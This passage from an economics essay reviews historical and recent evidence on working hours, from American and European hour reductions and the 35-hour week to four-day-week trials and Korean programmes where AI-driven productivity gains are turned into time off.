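The more productive person in this example gets the same consumption and less leisure, so everyone would have a reason to hide their ability. Korinek and Juelfs accept that no real government could reproduce the planner's solution. But actual economies are far from it. In *Who should work how much?*, Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2024) report that high- and low-wage people work almost the same hours, partly because households can't fully insure themselves against low income. In their model, perfect insurance would cut total hours by 7.7% and raise labour productivity by 9.6%, which together imply about 1% more output.

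A basic income partly makes up for the missing insurance. It raises *T* for everyone and lets the people who gain least from working stop first, whereas an equal cut in the working week takes as many hours from a surgeon as from a warehouse worker. Korinek and Juelfs add that when some people stop working, employers have to pay more to those who remain. For now, Korinek and Juelfs prefer benefits aimed at people in need, alongside a small basic income that would grow with the non-wage part of national income. If wages fell below the cost of survival, people without capital would need such a payment to live.

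Whether people are better off with free time or with income depends heavily on redistribution. Wolf and Shanker model a planner who can tell people how much to work and save but can't fully insure them against income risk. The planner would leave poor people's hours unchanged and have wealthy people work more. The low-paid workers in Washington State who wanted more hours may have needed the money rather than liked their jobs, and a basic income could change their answer.

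Work can also have value beyond pay. It can create friendships and political stability that benefit other people, and some workers may underestimate how much they need the routine. Korinek and Juelfs show that the ideal wage subsidy equals the benefit to others plus the benefit that workers overlook, both measured in money. Work also causes traffic jams and competition for status, so the sum can be negative, in which case the right policy is a tax.

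Korinek and Juelfs wouldn't make a basic income conditional on work, because people disagree about what the wider benefits of work are and there may be better ways to provide them. They note that people dread unemployment but on average become happier when they retire, which suggests that much depends on how society treats people who don't work. They conjecture that a society could learn to see the end of work as a kind of retirement, though this might take a generation. In the meantime, they would support jobs for people who want them.

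### Free time at 35 or at 60

In the example economy, the shorter week spreads 14,400 extra hours of free time from age 25 to 65, while earlier retirement puts them all after age 57. Someone who dies at 60 gets 12,600 of those hours with the shorter week but only 5,400 with earlier retirement. Someone who dies at 56 gets 11,160 with the shorter week and none with earlier retirement. Poorer people tend to die younger, so they stand to lose the most free time if it comes as earlier retirement.

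Most people are also healthier at 35 than later in life, and many have young children. Rebitzer and Taylor note that professionals' overwork peaks in the years when people start families. But physical work gets harder with age, so an hour off at 60 may spare a builder more strain than one at 35. Lachowska and colleagues found that workers under 25 wanted extra hours the most, while those aged 56–60 worked close to the hours they wanted. This could mean that free time becomes more valuable with age, or just that older people have more savings.

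Workers can save extra income and use it to retire earlier. With no new policy, the 25% productivity gain raises a worker's take-home pay by $11,475 a year. Someone who saved all of it from age 25 to 57 would have $367,200 even without interest, equal to eight years of take-home pay before the gain. They could retire at 57 and live on these savings, though their pension might later be smaller.

Saving income for retirement is much easier than spending a future pension early. A 35-year-old with small children and no savings generally can't borrow against a state pension due 30 years later. Cash during working life therefore gives people more choice than a larger pension, provided they can keep saving for decades. Many find that difficult, and some may prefer to have money held back for them. Loewenstein and Sicherman's *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* reports that surveyed workers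 preferred pay that rises over time to pay that falls, even though money received earlier can earn interest.

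## How working hours fell, and why the fall slowed

An American production worker put in 3,096 hours in 1870, or about 60 a week with no holidays. By 2000 the average American worker put in 1,878 hours a year. These figures come from *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005), which compiles annual hours for 14 countries.

| Hours a year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1938 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
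|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 1,756 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,187 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 1,760 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |

The figures up to 1938 are for full-time production workers. From 1950 they cover all workers, so part of the later fall reflects the growth of part-time jobs.

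American working hours fell very unevenly. They dropped by 196 in the 43 years before the First World War and by 584 in the next 16 years. About nine-tenths of the total fall had happened by 1950.

Work has shrunk even more as a share of life. Tabarrok writes on Marginal Revolution that it took up about 30% of a person's entire life in 1870 and takes up closer to 10% today. Whaples, an economic historian at Wake Forest University, reports Robert Fogel's estimates that work took up 81% of an American's available lifetime hours in 1880 and 41% in 1995. Those estimates leave out sleep, meals and washing, and count chores and commuting as work.

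Much of this change came in retirement. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, calculated that a 20-year-old British man's expected time outside paid work rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011, and that retirement accounted for 69% of the increase. Expected retirement lengthened by 11.7 years. Longer lives accounted for 8.8 of those years, as society went on supporting men from about the same age. Free time before retirement grew by only 21%, and holidays made up over half of that increase.

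### Wages, unions and law

Whaples surveyed economic historians, and over 80% agreed that economic growth and the higher wages it brought were the main reason the working week in American manufacturing shrank before the Great Depression. About two-thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main cause.

Whaples also studied 274 cities and 118 industries around the First World War, when the manufacturing week fell from about 55 hours to 51 in five years. Real wages rose by 18% over the same period, which explains about half of the drop. The wartime fall in immigration explains another fifth, because employers had fewer workers willing to accept very long hours. Union growth explains a seventh. Electrification and government policy also contributed.

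Wages appear to affect hours less in comparisons between workers. Huberman and Minns find that a 10% higher wage in 1870–1900 went with a 1% shorter week, after allowing for country, year and occupation. At that rate, doubling someone's pay would cut a 60-hour week only to about 56 hours. But this method removes any change that all countries shared in a given year, and factory hours tend to change for everyone at once. Higher pay may have made workers want shorter hours, but an employer, a union or a government still had to change the schedule.

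Unions tried to shorten working hours for over a century. Philadelphia's carpenters struck for a ten-hour day in 1791 and lost. After the Civil War the goal became eight hours, and eight states passed eight-hour laws, but these let employers and workers agree to longer days, so little changed. On May 1, 1886, workers across the country struck for the eight-hour day. They disagreed about pay, with some demanding ten hours' wages for eight hours' work and others willing to accept less. A few days later, at a rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square, an anarchist bomb killed police officers and turned the public against the movement. Whaples attributes the campaign's collapse partly to poor organisation, though the strikes shortened the week for an estimated 200,000 people.

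The American Federation of Labor (AFL), which became the dominant union body, wanted to win shorter hours by bargaining. It supported legal limits for women and children but was wary of them for men (Samuel 2000, *Troubled passage*). Massachusetts passed the first enforceable ten-hour law in 1874, for women only. By 1920 such laws covered just 12% of employees nationally, and Whaples finds they had little effect on average hours in the cities where they applied. States may have passed them after hours had fallen.

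Federal pressure during the war mattered more. Congress gave railway workers a basic eight-hour day in 1916 to avert a national strike, and the National War Labor Board nearly always ruled for eight hours in disputes it heard. By 1919 the standard work week was six eight-hour days.

In Europe, extending the vote may have helped shorten working hours. Huberman and Minns estimate that if turnout in the Netherlands in 1880 had been 65%, as in France, instead of 20%, the Dutch working week would have been about two hours shorter. The estimate is statistically weak, but the mechanism is plausible, since new working-class voters could elect politicians who would pass labour laws.

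### The 30-hour bill and the 40-hour law

In the Great Depression, American employers cut hours because they had too little work to offer. By 1932 about half of them had shortened the week, and the AFL was calling for a federal limit of 30 hours a week to spread the remaining work among more people. In 1933 the Senate passed Senator Hugo Black's 30-hour bill by 53 votes to 30. Some observers expected it to become law within a month.

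President Franklin Roosevelt first supported the bill, then backed away. He disliked a clause banning imports made by people who worked longer than 30 hours, and business leaders persuaded him that the limit could be disastrous. He supported the National Industrial Recovery Act instead, under which each industry wrote a code for wages and hours.

The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt sees an implicit bargain in that law, in which unions dropped the 30-hour bill in return for a legal right to organise and bargain, and employers accepted the codes because they feared something worse. Whaples notes that most historians explain the law's passage in other ways. The codes set a 40-hour weekly limit for about half of the employees they covered, and a longer one for nearly 40%.

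The Supreme Court struck down the codes in 1935. According to Grossman's *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, a US Labor Department history, Labor Secretary Frances Perkins had already put a broader wages-and-hours bill in a desk drawer. She brought it out after the Court changed course in 1937 and upheld a state minimum wage. Black, who had written the 30-hour bill, now sponsored one for 40 hours.

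Union leaders nearly defeated the bill. The AFL feared that a federal board setting standards for each industry would replace bargaining, while its new rival, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, accepted a board. In December 1937 the House sent the bill back to committee. Samuel quotes Perkins's description of "the AFL and the NAM [the manufacturers' lobby] fighting cordially on the same side" in 1938.

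The Fair Labor Standards Act passed in June 1938. It required time-and-a-half pay for work beyond 44 hours a week, and the threshold fell to 42 hours in 1939 and 40 in 1940, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Celebrating 75 Years of the Fair Labor Standards Act*. The industries the Act covered employed only about a fifth of the labour force.

The average American production worker was already down to about 37 hours a week in 1938, according to Huberman and Minns's figures. The Act therefore did little to lower the average and probably mattered more for limiting how far it rose again. But it had only a weak effect when demand was strong. Manufacturing hours climbed to 44 a week during the Second World War, then settled near 40.

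The cereal maker Kellogg's introduced six-hour shifts in 1930. After the Second World War, 87% of the women and 71% of the men voted to return to six-hour shifts. By 1957 only about a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still worked six hours, and the last six-hour department switched to eight in 1985.

Hunnicutt interviewed Kellogg's workers, who said they needed the money to buy things and keep up with the neighbours. Several men also said that their wives didn't want them around the house. Whaples cautions that people can change their account of their reasons years later. Management also had a reason to favour longer shifts, because health insurance costs the same for a worker on six hours as for one on eight. Still, these workers knew what the extra free time was like, and most gave it up for money.

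### Keynes's 15-hour week

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that in a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would be enough. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, finds American output per person on track for the eightfold rise. But the average American work week was 38.5 hours in 2012, the same as in 1980.

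The forecast was plausible. The full-time American workweek had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and by Friedman's count it was just under 39 by 1970. Any explanation of why the forecast was wrong has to account for why the decline stopped.

Friedman rejects several explanations for the slowdown because they don't fit its timing. Social habits change slowly, but the working week had already shrunk by almost half despite them. The move from farms and factories to offices made work less unpleasant, but it began long before 1970. Americans may also rely more on the workplace for friendship and identity, but the evidence is patchy and nothing ties the change to the 1970s.

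Friedman attributes the slower fall in hours to inequality. Average output kept growing, but the typical family stopped getting much of the gain, so it had little extra pay to give up for time off. Median family income grew by 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by 0.3% a year from then until 2012.

Two facts count against this as the main explanation. First, hourly pay for ordinary workers rose by 73% after inflation between 1947 and 1973, yet annual hours fell by only 3% between 1950 and 1973, according to Huberman and Minns. American workers were already taking nearly all of their gains as money when those gains were large and widely shared. Kellogg's workers made the same choice in those years.

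Second, the stagnant-pay explanation does not fit the evidence on who cut their hours. If stagnant pay had kept people at work, the well educated should have taken the most time off, because their pay grew fastest. But Whaples reports that from 1940 to the 1980s, long hours became more common among well-educated men and less common among men with little schooling. Crafts finds a similar pattern in Britain, where highly educated men did more paid work in 2014 than in 1974.

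Linda Bell and Richard Freeman's account of how inequality affects hours fits this better. When pay is very unequal, promotion is worth more, so people gain more by working longer than their colleagues. The young lawyers who worked long hours to become partners were responding to that kind of reward. Inequality may therefore have kept hours higher by making long hours profitable for some people, as well as by holding down everyone else's pay.

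Crafts argues that Keynes's forecast was more accurate than it seems. The 15-hour week Keynes predicted would have given a British man of 1931 about 52% more waking time outside paid work. The actual increase over a lifetime was 58%, once retirement is included. Men spent some of this extra time on housework as more married women got jobs, and leisure alone rose by 37% to 48%. Keynes had in mind a short week throughout adult life, so counting retirement is a generous way to judge his forecast. Retirement also helps explain why the working week didn't fall as far as he expected, because people who expect two decades of it have to save, and they can't do that easily on 15 hours' work a week.

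### Why Europeans took more time off

In 1960 Americans worked 2,033 hours a year, the French 2,025 and Germans 2,144. In 2000 Americans worked over 400 hours a year more than the French or the Germans.

In 2004, the economist Edward Prescott argued that Europeans worked less than Americans because of higher taxes. Someone who earns $30 an hour keeps $21 if tax takes 30%, but only $15 if it takes 50%, so the higher tax encourages shorter hours through the substitution effect. Prescott concluded that Americans and Europeans would choose similar hours if they faced similar taxes.

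However, taxes also have an income effect, since people left with less money may work more. In most of Huberman and Minns's estimates, higher pay goes with slightly shorter hours, so a tax that only lowered take-home pay might lengthen them. Prescott's explanation holds only if governments return much of the revenue as pensions, healthcare and other benefits, which cancels most of the income effect.

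Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote argued in 2005 that unions and labour regulation explain most of the gap in working hours between Europe and the United States. The way Europeans take their extra free time supports this argument. By 2000 German workers had 42.5 days of holiday a year and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns calculate that this explains 45% of the difference in annual hours between the two countries. The shorter German week explains only about 5%, and differences in who has a job explain the rest. European governments guarantee paid leave by law, while the United States has no statutory minimum. If workers were only reacting to their own tax rates, they would be unlikely to all end up with the same long holiday as their colleagues.

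Union membership alone has a modest effect on working hours. Huberman and Minns estimate that between 1950 and 2000, an extra ten percentage points of membership went with about 0.8% fewer hours a year. At that rate, a 50-point difference in membership would account for only a 4% difference in hours, while Germans worked 22% less than Americans in 2000. Membership figures may understate what unions achieve, since unions can also win laws and agreements that cover non-members.

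Huberman and Minns think the difference began earlier than either side suggests. In 1900, before high taxes or strong unions existed, Germans already had 18 days off and Americans had five. They suggest that Americans lived closer to their jobs because land was plentiful, so travelling to work on more days was less of a burden. Public policy then reinforced the difference. Early European unemployment insurance paid people whose employers had cut their hours in a slump, while the American and Canadian schemes excluded them.

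They describe this as speculation, and old commuting habits can't easily explain why German hours fell by 345 between 1973 and 2000 while American hours fell by 64. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to challenge both their method and their scepticism about using policy to shorten hours.

Unions and regulation seem to explain the divergence in working hours since the 1970s better than taxes do, mainly because so much of the gap comes from differences in holidays. Taxes may have added to it. Countries with high taxes also tend to have strong unions and long legal holidays, so the two effects are hard to measure separately.

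### Hours now, and where the gains since 1980 went

Workers averaged 1,800 hours in the United States in 2025, 1,332 in Germany, 1,498 in France and 1,833 in South Korea, according to the latest OECD figures, reported in Financial News' *South Korea's annual working hours last year totaled 1,833* (2026). The figures below for earlier years are from the same OECD series, as published in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute.

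| Hours a year | 1985 | 2000 | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,810 | 1,800 |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,425 | 1,332 |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,528 | 1,498 |
| South Korea | – | – | 2,163 | 1,833 |

JILPT warns that countries measure hours differently, so the figures are better for tracking one country over time than for comparing levels between countries. The figures also include part-time workers.

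South Korea has cut its working year by 330 hours since 2010, more than the United States has since 1950. Financial News attributes this to the five-day week, a 52-hour weekly limit introduced in 2018 and more paid public holidays. The government now wants to reduce annual hours to the 1,700s by 2030 and is promoting a four-and-a-half-day week. France has cut its working year by only 44 hours since 2000, despite its 35-hour week laws.

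Americans have taken very little of their recent productivity gains as free time. Their working year has shortened by 4% since 1985, compared with 20% in Germany and 9% in France. Schor estimates that less than 8% of American productivity growth since 1973 went into shorter hours.

The rest became output, and for decades almost none of it went to ordinary workers' hourly wages. Friedman reports that non-supervisory workers earned an average of $21.23 an hour in 1973 and $20.13 in 2013, in 2013 dollars and excluding benefits such as health insurance. More of the gain went to better-paid employees and to owners, as wages became more unequal and the labour share fell. Some of it paid for replacing equipment that wore out or became obsolete more quickly, which didn't raise anyone's living standard.

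The split of productivity gains between pay and profits is harder to estimate than the share taken as free time, but even a small fall in the labour share changes that split a lot. Suppose productivity doubles from $100 to $200 an hour while the labour share falls from 65% to 60%. Workers' income rises from $65 to $120 an hour, so they receive 55% of the gain and owners receive 45%. Workers' income includes executives' bonuses, so most workers could still go without a raise.

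## What happened when the working week was cut

People have usually campaigned for a shorter working week to protect their health or gain free time. When unemployment is high, they often also hope to create jobs by sharing the work among more people. Hunt (1998), in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*, describes how this idea returned to European politics as unemployment rose from about 1975. France and Germany then cut the working week by several hours, and economists have compared the affected workers and firms with others to measure the effects on jobs, pay and output.

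Work-sharing cuts each person's hours so that more people can be employed, but it raises the employer's wage bill if monthly pay stays the same. For example, 35 people on a 39-hour week work 1,365 hours a week in total. If they all move to 35 hours, their employer needs 39 people to fill the same hours, so it could hire four unemployed people. But it would then pay 39 salaries instead of 35 for the same work, which is 11.4% more. Unless somebody covers that cost, the employer may not hire the four extra people.

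### France takes off one hour

In February 1982, François Mitterrand's government cut the standard French week from 40 hours to 39. The decree guaranteed the monthly pay of workers on the minimum wage, and the government recommended that employers do the same for everyone else. More than 90% of workers kept their monthly pay, so an hour of their work cost about 2.6% more.

Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, used labour-force surveys to follow individual workers through the cut from 40 to 39 hours. They compared people who had worked 40 hours a week in March 1981 with similar people on 36 to 39 hours, who already complied with the new limit. The 40-hour workers were more likely to be out of work a year later, and Crépon and Kramarz estimate that 2% to 4% of them lost their jobs because of the cut. They found a similar result at firms that were slow to apply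 the decree, where people still on 40 hours in April 1982 were later more likely to lose their jobs than people who had already moved to 39.

Minimum-wage workers did worst, with extra job losses of around 8%. Employers couldn't reduce their monthly pay, and the government had raised the minimum wage by 5% the previous July, so an hour of their work cost 7.5% more in mid-1982 than a year earlier. The pay guarantee covered only people already in their jobs. A new recruit on the minimum wage got 39 hours' pay for 39 hours' work, about 100 francs (then $20) a month less than a colleague, which gave employers a reason to replace existing staff. Because some of the lost jobs went to other people, Crépon and Kramarz estimate that job losses of 8% reduced employment in this group by only about 2% a year.

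Hunt reports that within a year, before this evidence was available, politicians on all sides had judged the 1982 law a failure, apparently because unemployment was still rising. That was a poor test, since unemployment might have risen faster without the law, but the surveys show no sign that the law created jobs.

### Germany and Portugal

In West Germany, unions led the move to a shorter week. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, won a 38.5-hour week after a long strike in 1984 and had reached 35 hours by 1995. Other industries followed at different speeds, and Hunt (1996), in *The Response of Wages and Actual Hours Worked*, compared those that had cut their hours with those that had not. Hunt found that in manufacturing each hour cut from the standard week reduced the time people actually worked by 0.85 to 1 hour, so employers did not just replace the lost hours with overtime. The hourly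 wage rose by an extra 2–3% for each hour cut, which was enough to keep monthly pay level with pay in industries where hours hadn't changed.

People with jobs did about as well as they could from a shorter week, but Hunt (1999), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, detected no gain for unemployed people. Hunt concludes that the cuts may have reduced employment between 1984 and 1994. The unions had said they wanted to create jobs, but Hunt raises the possibility that they also wanted the cuts as a way to get larger hourly raises than they could have won openly.

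Hunt also found that when German men's standard hours fell, their wives worked less. The men's monthly pay had held up, so the couples had no new need to save or earn. The most likely explanation is that people value time off more when their partner is home too, though Hunt's result alone can't establish that.

Portugal cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in 1996 without lowering pay or compensating employers. This made an hour of work by someone on the full 44 hours 10% more expensive. Employment and output fell at firms that had to make the change, most likely because monthly salaries did not fall. Pedro Raposo and Jan van Ours followed workers instead of firms and found that people whose hours were cut became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, while their monthly pay stayed about the same. Both findings could be right if firms kept their existing workers and hired fewer new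 ones.

A single reform can coincide with other changes, as France's did with a rise in the minimum wage. *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions* (Batut, Garnero and Tondini, 2022) therefore pools data on five national cuts made in Europe between 1995 and 2007. In each country, it compares industries where many people worked more than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours fell in the more affected industries, but employment did not rise.

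### The 35-hour week

France tried again in 1998 with a much larger cut, from 39 hours a week to 35 at the same monthly pay. The deadline was 2000 for larger firms and 2002 for those with about 20 workers or fewer. Firms that signed an agreement to shorten hours paid lower payroll taxes on low-wage workers. Later governments loosened the law, but by then economists had several years of data.

Early evaluations credited France's reform with 300,000 to 400,000 jobs. According to *The Effects of reducing working hours on Employment*, the labour ministry's forecasts differed most from its later evaluations on the length of the working week, which fell by less than the forecasters had assumed.

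Alsace and Moselle seemed to offer a cleaner test of whether the 35-hour week created jobs. They belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918 and still have two public holidays that the rest of France lacks, Good Friday and December 26. Firms there could count these days towards the reduction in hours, so they only had to cut the week to 35 hours and 21 minutes. In *Using Alsace-Moselle Local Laws to Build a Difference-in-Differences Estimation Strategy* (2009), Chemin and Wasmer found that hours fell by less in Alsace-Moselle and that employment did no worse there. They took this as a reason to doubt that the 35-hour week created jobs.

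The test used a difference of only twenty-one minutes to judge a four-hour cut, and Chemin and Wasmer's own figures were compatible with 155,000 new jobs across France. A more serious problem emerged when Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, tried to reproduce the results. The statistical software had treated every firm of unknown size as a large one, and in four of the years it put all workers in large firms. After correcting this and allowing for the region's position on the German border, Godechot found that hours had fallen as much in Alsace-Moselle as anywhere else. If so, the region can't serve as a comparison. Chemin and Wasmer replied and later published a correction, *Erratum* (2017).

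The best evidence on the 35-hour week came out in July 2026. In *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026) compared firms that had 22–48 employees in 1997, which had to switch in 2000, with firms that had 10–18 and could wait. They followed both groups from 1994 to 2001 in tax and payroll records. Because some firms had many full-time staff but few workers on wages low enough to qualify for much tax relief, the researchers could also separate the effect of shorter hours from that of the tax cuts.

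| Effect on the larger firms by 2001 | Shorter hours alone | With the payroll tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | −4% | no change |
| Total hours worked | −9.5% | −6% |
| Output (value added) | −1.6% | −1% |

These are averages over all the larger firms, and they understate what happened in a firm that switched. Some large firms had not yet moved to 35 hours, while some small ones had moved early to get the tax cut, so the legal deadline explains only about 35 switches per hundred firms. The estimates imply that a typical firm that switched had about 11% fewer jobs if it got no tax relief, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 18% fewer. Work-sharing was supposed to produce 11.4% more jobs.

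For each job the tax cuts saved, the government gave up revenue equal to 63% of a worker's annual gross wage. Carry and colleagues' results suggest that the cuts did protect jobs, since employment held steady only in firms that got substantial relief. By contrast, Attac, a French campaign group that defends the 35-hour week, has argued that no reasonable economist could credit the tax cuts with the jobs that appeared.

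Even this result hides losses among lower-skilled workers. The reform was meant to help the unemployed, but *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (Roussille, Carry and colleagues, 2026) reports that these workers lost both jobs and earnings. Firms made up for the shorter hours of their managers and professionals by hiring more of them, and those employees' earnings did not change. Lower-skilled workers' wages absorbed 70% of the fall in output, and profits absorbed the rest.

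Hours fell by 6% but output by only 1%, so each hour produced about 5% more. Part of this gain came from the shift towards more skilled staff, and part from having more equipment per hour of labour. After allowing for both, Carry and colleagues still find a productivity gain of about 2%. Shorter hours seem to make people or firms somewhat more efficient, but not nearly enough to offset a 10% cut in the working week.

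### Why the extra jobs did not appear

Overtime is one reason. Suppose a firm's staff work 42 hours a week, the standard week is 40, and overtime earns an extra 25%. Each person costs the firm 42.5 hours' regular pay a week. If the government cuts the standard week to 38 hours and the staff still work 42, each person costs 43 hours' pay. A new worker on the same schedule now costs more, but an extra hour of overtime from an existing worker costs the same as before. The firm has a reason to use more overtime and employ fewer people, as Hunt's model predicts. In practice, German overtime barely rose, but in France after 1982, about a fifth of the workforce kept working the same week and got overtime pay for the last hour.

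The larger reason is that unions and governments promised workers they would not lose monthly pay, so an hour of work became more expensive in nearly every reform. Firms responded by raising prices, which reduced their sales, and by replacing some workers with machines or more skilled staff. Keeping hourly pay the same would have avoided this, but workers would then have given up income in exchange for free time.

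Advocates of a shorter week often say that it will create jobs and that better-rested workers will get more done, but these claims conflict. If the 35 people in the opening example become 11.4% more productive, they finish the old week's work in 35 hours. The employer can keep paying their old salaries without losing money, and has no reason to hire the other four. If they don't become more productive, the employer has work for four more people but no money to pay them.

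This limits what anyone should expect from a shorter week as a response to AI. A cut in hours that matches a productivity gain can protect jobs that the gain would otherwise have eliminated, but it won't create jobs for people who are already out of work. The French and German cuts came before productivity had risen enough to offset them. At 1.5% a year, productivity takes about seven years to rise by the 11.4% needed to offset the French cut, and French employers got two to four years' notice.

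Payroll tax cuts kept French employment steady by shifting part of the cost of the shorter week to taxpayers, but few countries have copied them. Carry and colleagues list eleven national reforms since 1983 that kept pay the same, and only France's and Belgium's came with tax relief. Mexico's reform, adopted in 2026, cuts the week from 48 hours to 40 without tax relief. That implies a 20% rise in hourly pay for someone who works the full 48 hours, which Mexican employers will find much easier to absorb if it is phased in gradually.

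Hanbury et al. (2023) read the record more favourably in *Working less for more*, a review of 14 studies of the economic effects of shorter hours. They judged that shorter hours had a small but positive effect on employment, unclear effects on productivity and some harm to careers. Their review came before Carry and colleagues' work, which separated the effects of shorter hours from those of subsidies. Without that separation, job gains from subsidies can be wrongly credited to work-sharing.

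### Four-day weeks by choice

Hanbury et al. found firmer evidence on wellbeing. Across 18 studies, shorter hours generally improved health and reduced conflict between work and family. Much of the recent evidence comes from companies that volunteered to try a four-day week. 4 Day Week Global, a non-profit that promotes the idea, has run pilots with 245 organisations, according to Axios. Schor leads its research.

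In 2025 Wen Fan, Schor and colleagues published the largest evaluation of these trials, in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, before and after six months of shorter hours at full pay. They also surveyed 285 employees at 12 companies that made no change. Employees in the trials reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, while the comparison group showed no such improvement. Better sleep, less fatigue and a greater sense of being capable at work accounted for much of the effect.

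There are good reasons to discount these results somewhat. The companies chose to take part, so their managers probably expected the four-day week to suit them. Employees who wanted to keep their Fridays off knew that positive answers would help. And most companies spent several weeks before the trial cutting pointless meetings and other wasted time, which might have made people happier even on a five-day week.

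Fan and colleagues acknowledge the problems of volunteering and self-reporting, and they call for randomised trials. Their best evidence against these objections is that wellbeing improved most among people whose own hours fell most. If enthusiasm for the trial explained the whole improvement, employees who still worked nearly as long as before should have reported similar gains. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the people who managed to cut their hours may have been those whose workload happened to ease. But it is hard to believe that the whole improvement is imaginary, especially as the older studies found the same pattern.

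How hours are cut also seems to matter. Hanbury et al. suggest that whole days off do more good than shorter days. The South Korean government now pays employers who let parents work an hour less. In *올해 ‘육아기 10시 출근제’ 도입…연구 결과는 “총 근로시간 같으면 만족도 안 커*, 이 (2026) reports research finding that people become more satisfied with their work-life balance mainly when their total hours fall, and that moving the same hours around helps much less. Squeezing 40 hours into four long days may therefore disappoint people.

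The trials provide much less evidence about the economy. Fan and colleagues measured how employees felt, not what their employers produced. Batut, Garnero and Tondini warned in a column for CEPR, a network of European economists, that trials that companies choose to join may not be able to show how a shorter week affects jobs and productivity. Such trials will attract software firms that think they can fit their work into four days, but not hospitals that know they can't. The trials do establish that a fair number of employers can shorten the week without obvious harm, but that is little evidence of what would happen under a law that covers everyone.

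### The Busan subway cleaners

In August 2026 the cleaners of the Busan Metro in South Korea went from a six-day, 45-hour week to a five-day, 40-hour week on the same monthly pay. It was the first cut in hours in the metro's 40-year history. Machines made it possible, according to the Korea Times' *From 6 days to 5* (2026). The operating company put wet vacuum cleaners in all 109 stations, and one pass of the machine cleans a floor that used to need three or four passes with a mop. The case is relevant to Fuest's objection to the four-day week, which was that many jobs can't be done faster, because subway cleaning looks like one of those jobs.

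The company agreed because it wanted to end the overnight shift. On that shift, 32 cleaners worked with harsh chemicals and heavy equipment from 11 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. and were at high risk of injury. The vacuum cleaners took over the floor washing, and the night crew moved to day shifts.

Machines did not cover all the lost hours. The union asked for 192 more staff and, after 32 rounds of negotiation, got 51. The company said it could not afford more without cutting wages. It also slowed future pay rises and redesigned the wage system, so the cleaners are paying for part of their extra day off. Their hourly pay still rose by 12.5% at the start.

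In a union survey during the pilot, 85% of members were satisfied with the five-day week. Lee Hyang-suk, 59, was planning the first overnight family trip since starting the job three years earlier. But on most days, every team now has someone off. When the reporter visited Deokcheon Station, three of the nine morning cleaners were off. The union says that some people are doing the work of two or three and that minor accidents such as slips and falls have become more common. Work-sharing created 51 jobs here, but the cleaners on duty have had to do much of the work that further hires would have done.

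### Paying firms for a half-day off

The Busan agreement came as South Korea was promoting a four-and-a-half-day week. Since January 2026 the government's "Work-Life Balance +4.5" project has subsidised small and medium-sized firms that shorten their hours without cutting pay. 김 (2026) reports in *노동시간 단축 지원에 347곳 참여…정부, 내년엔 야간노동도 지원* that the project had signed up 347 workplaces by December, against a target of 220. Seventy per cent of them had 50 employees or fewer, and 149 were manufacturers, the largest group. The manufacturers' participation is encouraging, because critics usually assume that a shorter week suits only office workers.

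But most of the cuts were small. Only 80 of the 347 workplaces took four hours or more off the week, and these are the ones that run a full four-and-a-half-day week without a pay cut (김, 2026, *정부 지원 '근로시간 단축' 4곳 중 1곳은 임금 안 깎는 주4.5일제*). An engineering firm in Busan gives its staff every second Friday afternoon off, so the average week is 38 hours. The firm said it did this to stop young workers leaving for the Seoul area, and that far fewer people now quit (이, 2026, *금요일 조기 퇴근 등 ‘워라밸+4.5’ 기업, 66%가 50인 이하 사업장*).

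Next year's target is 310 workplaces, fewer than joined this year. A country with millions of businesses won't change its working week at that pace, though the project may show hesitant employers what is possible. French governments offered similar incentives in the decade after 1982, and Hunt reports that few firms responded.

Subsidies can also go to firms that later withdraw. Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, ran a four-and-a-half-day scheme, and 17.6% of the participating firms dropped out. The province had paid them more than 900 million won (over $600,000) for shorter hours and attendance software, and recovered none of it, according to 이데일리's *경기도 주4.5일 참여기업 17.6% '중도포기'…지원금 환수 '0원'* (2026). A provincial councillor called this a waste of money. The dropout rate isn't bad for an experiment, but it suggests some firms found the shorter week too costly even with public money.

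### What firms do with time that AI saves

A few employers have turned time saved by AI into time off. In December 2026 the foundation that runs the Korean project presented three firms that had let people leave early on Fridays, held fewer meetings and given their staff generative AI. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *직장인들 꿈꾸는 ‘주 4.5일제’ 도입했더니 벌어진 일* (2026) reports a 15% rise in productivity and a monthly report that now takes four days to write instead of 14. Cutting four hours from a 40-hour week without losing output requires a productivity gain of 11%, so 15% would cover it and leave some extra output for the employer. In October the foundation had presented two Busan firms with a gain of 8%, which would not quite cover a half-day. The foundation picks success stories to present, and it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI and how much from holding fewer meetings.

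Convictional, a software start-up with just 12 employees, moved to a 32-hour week because of AI. Its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, told Axios that AI speeds up writing code but not everything else, and that the extra day off is meant to keep people fresh for the creative part of the job. He expects the firm to benefit from its staff being rested, which differs from the usual argument about sharing the gain.

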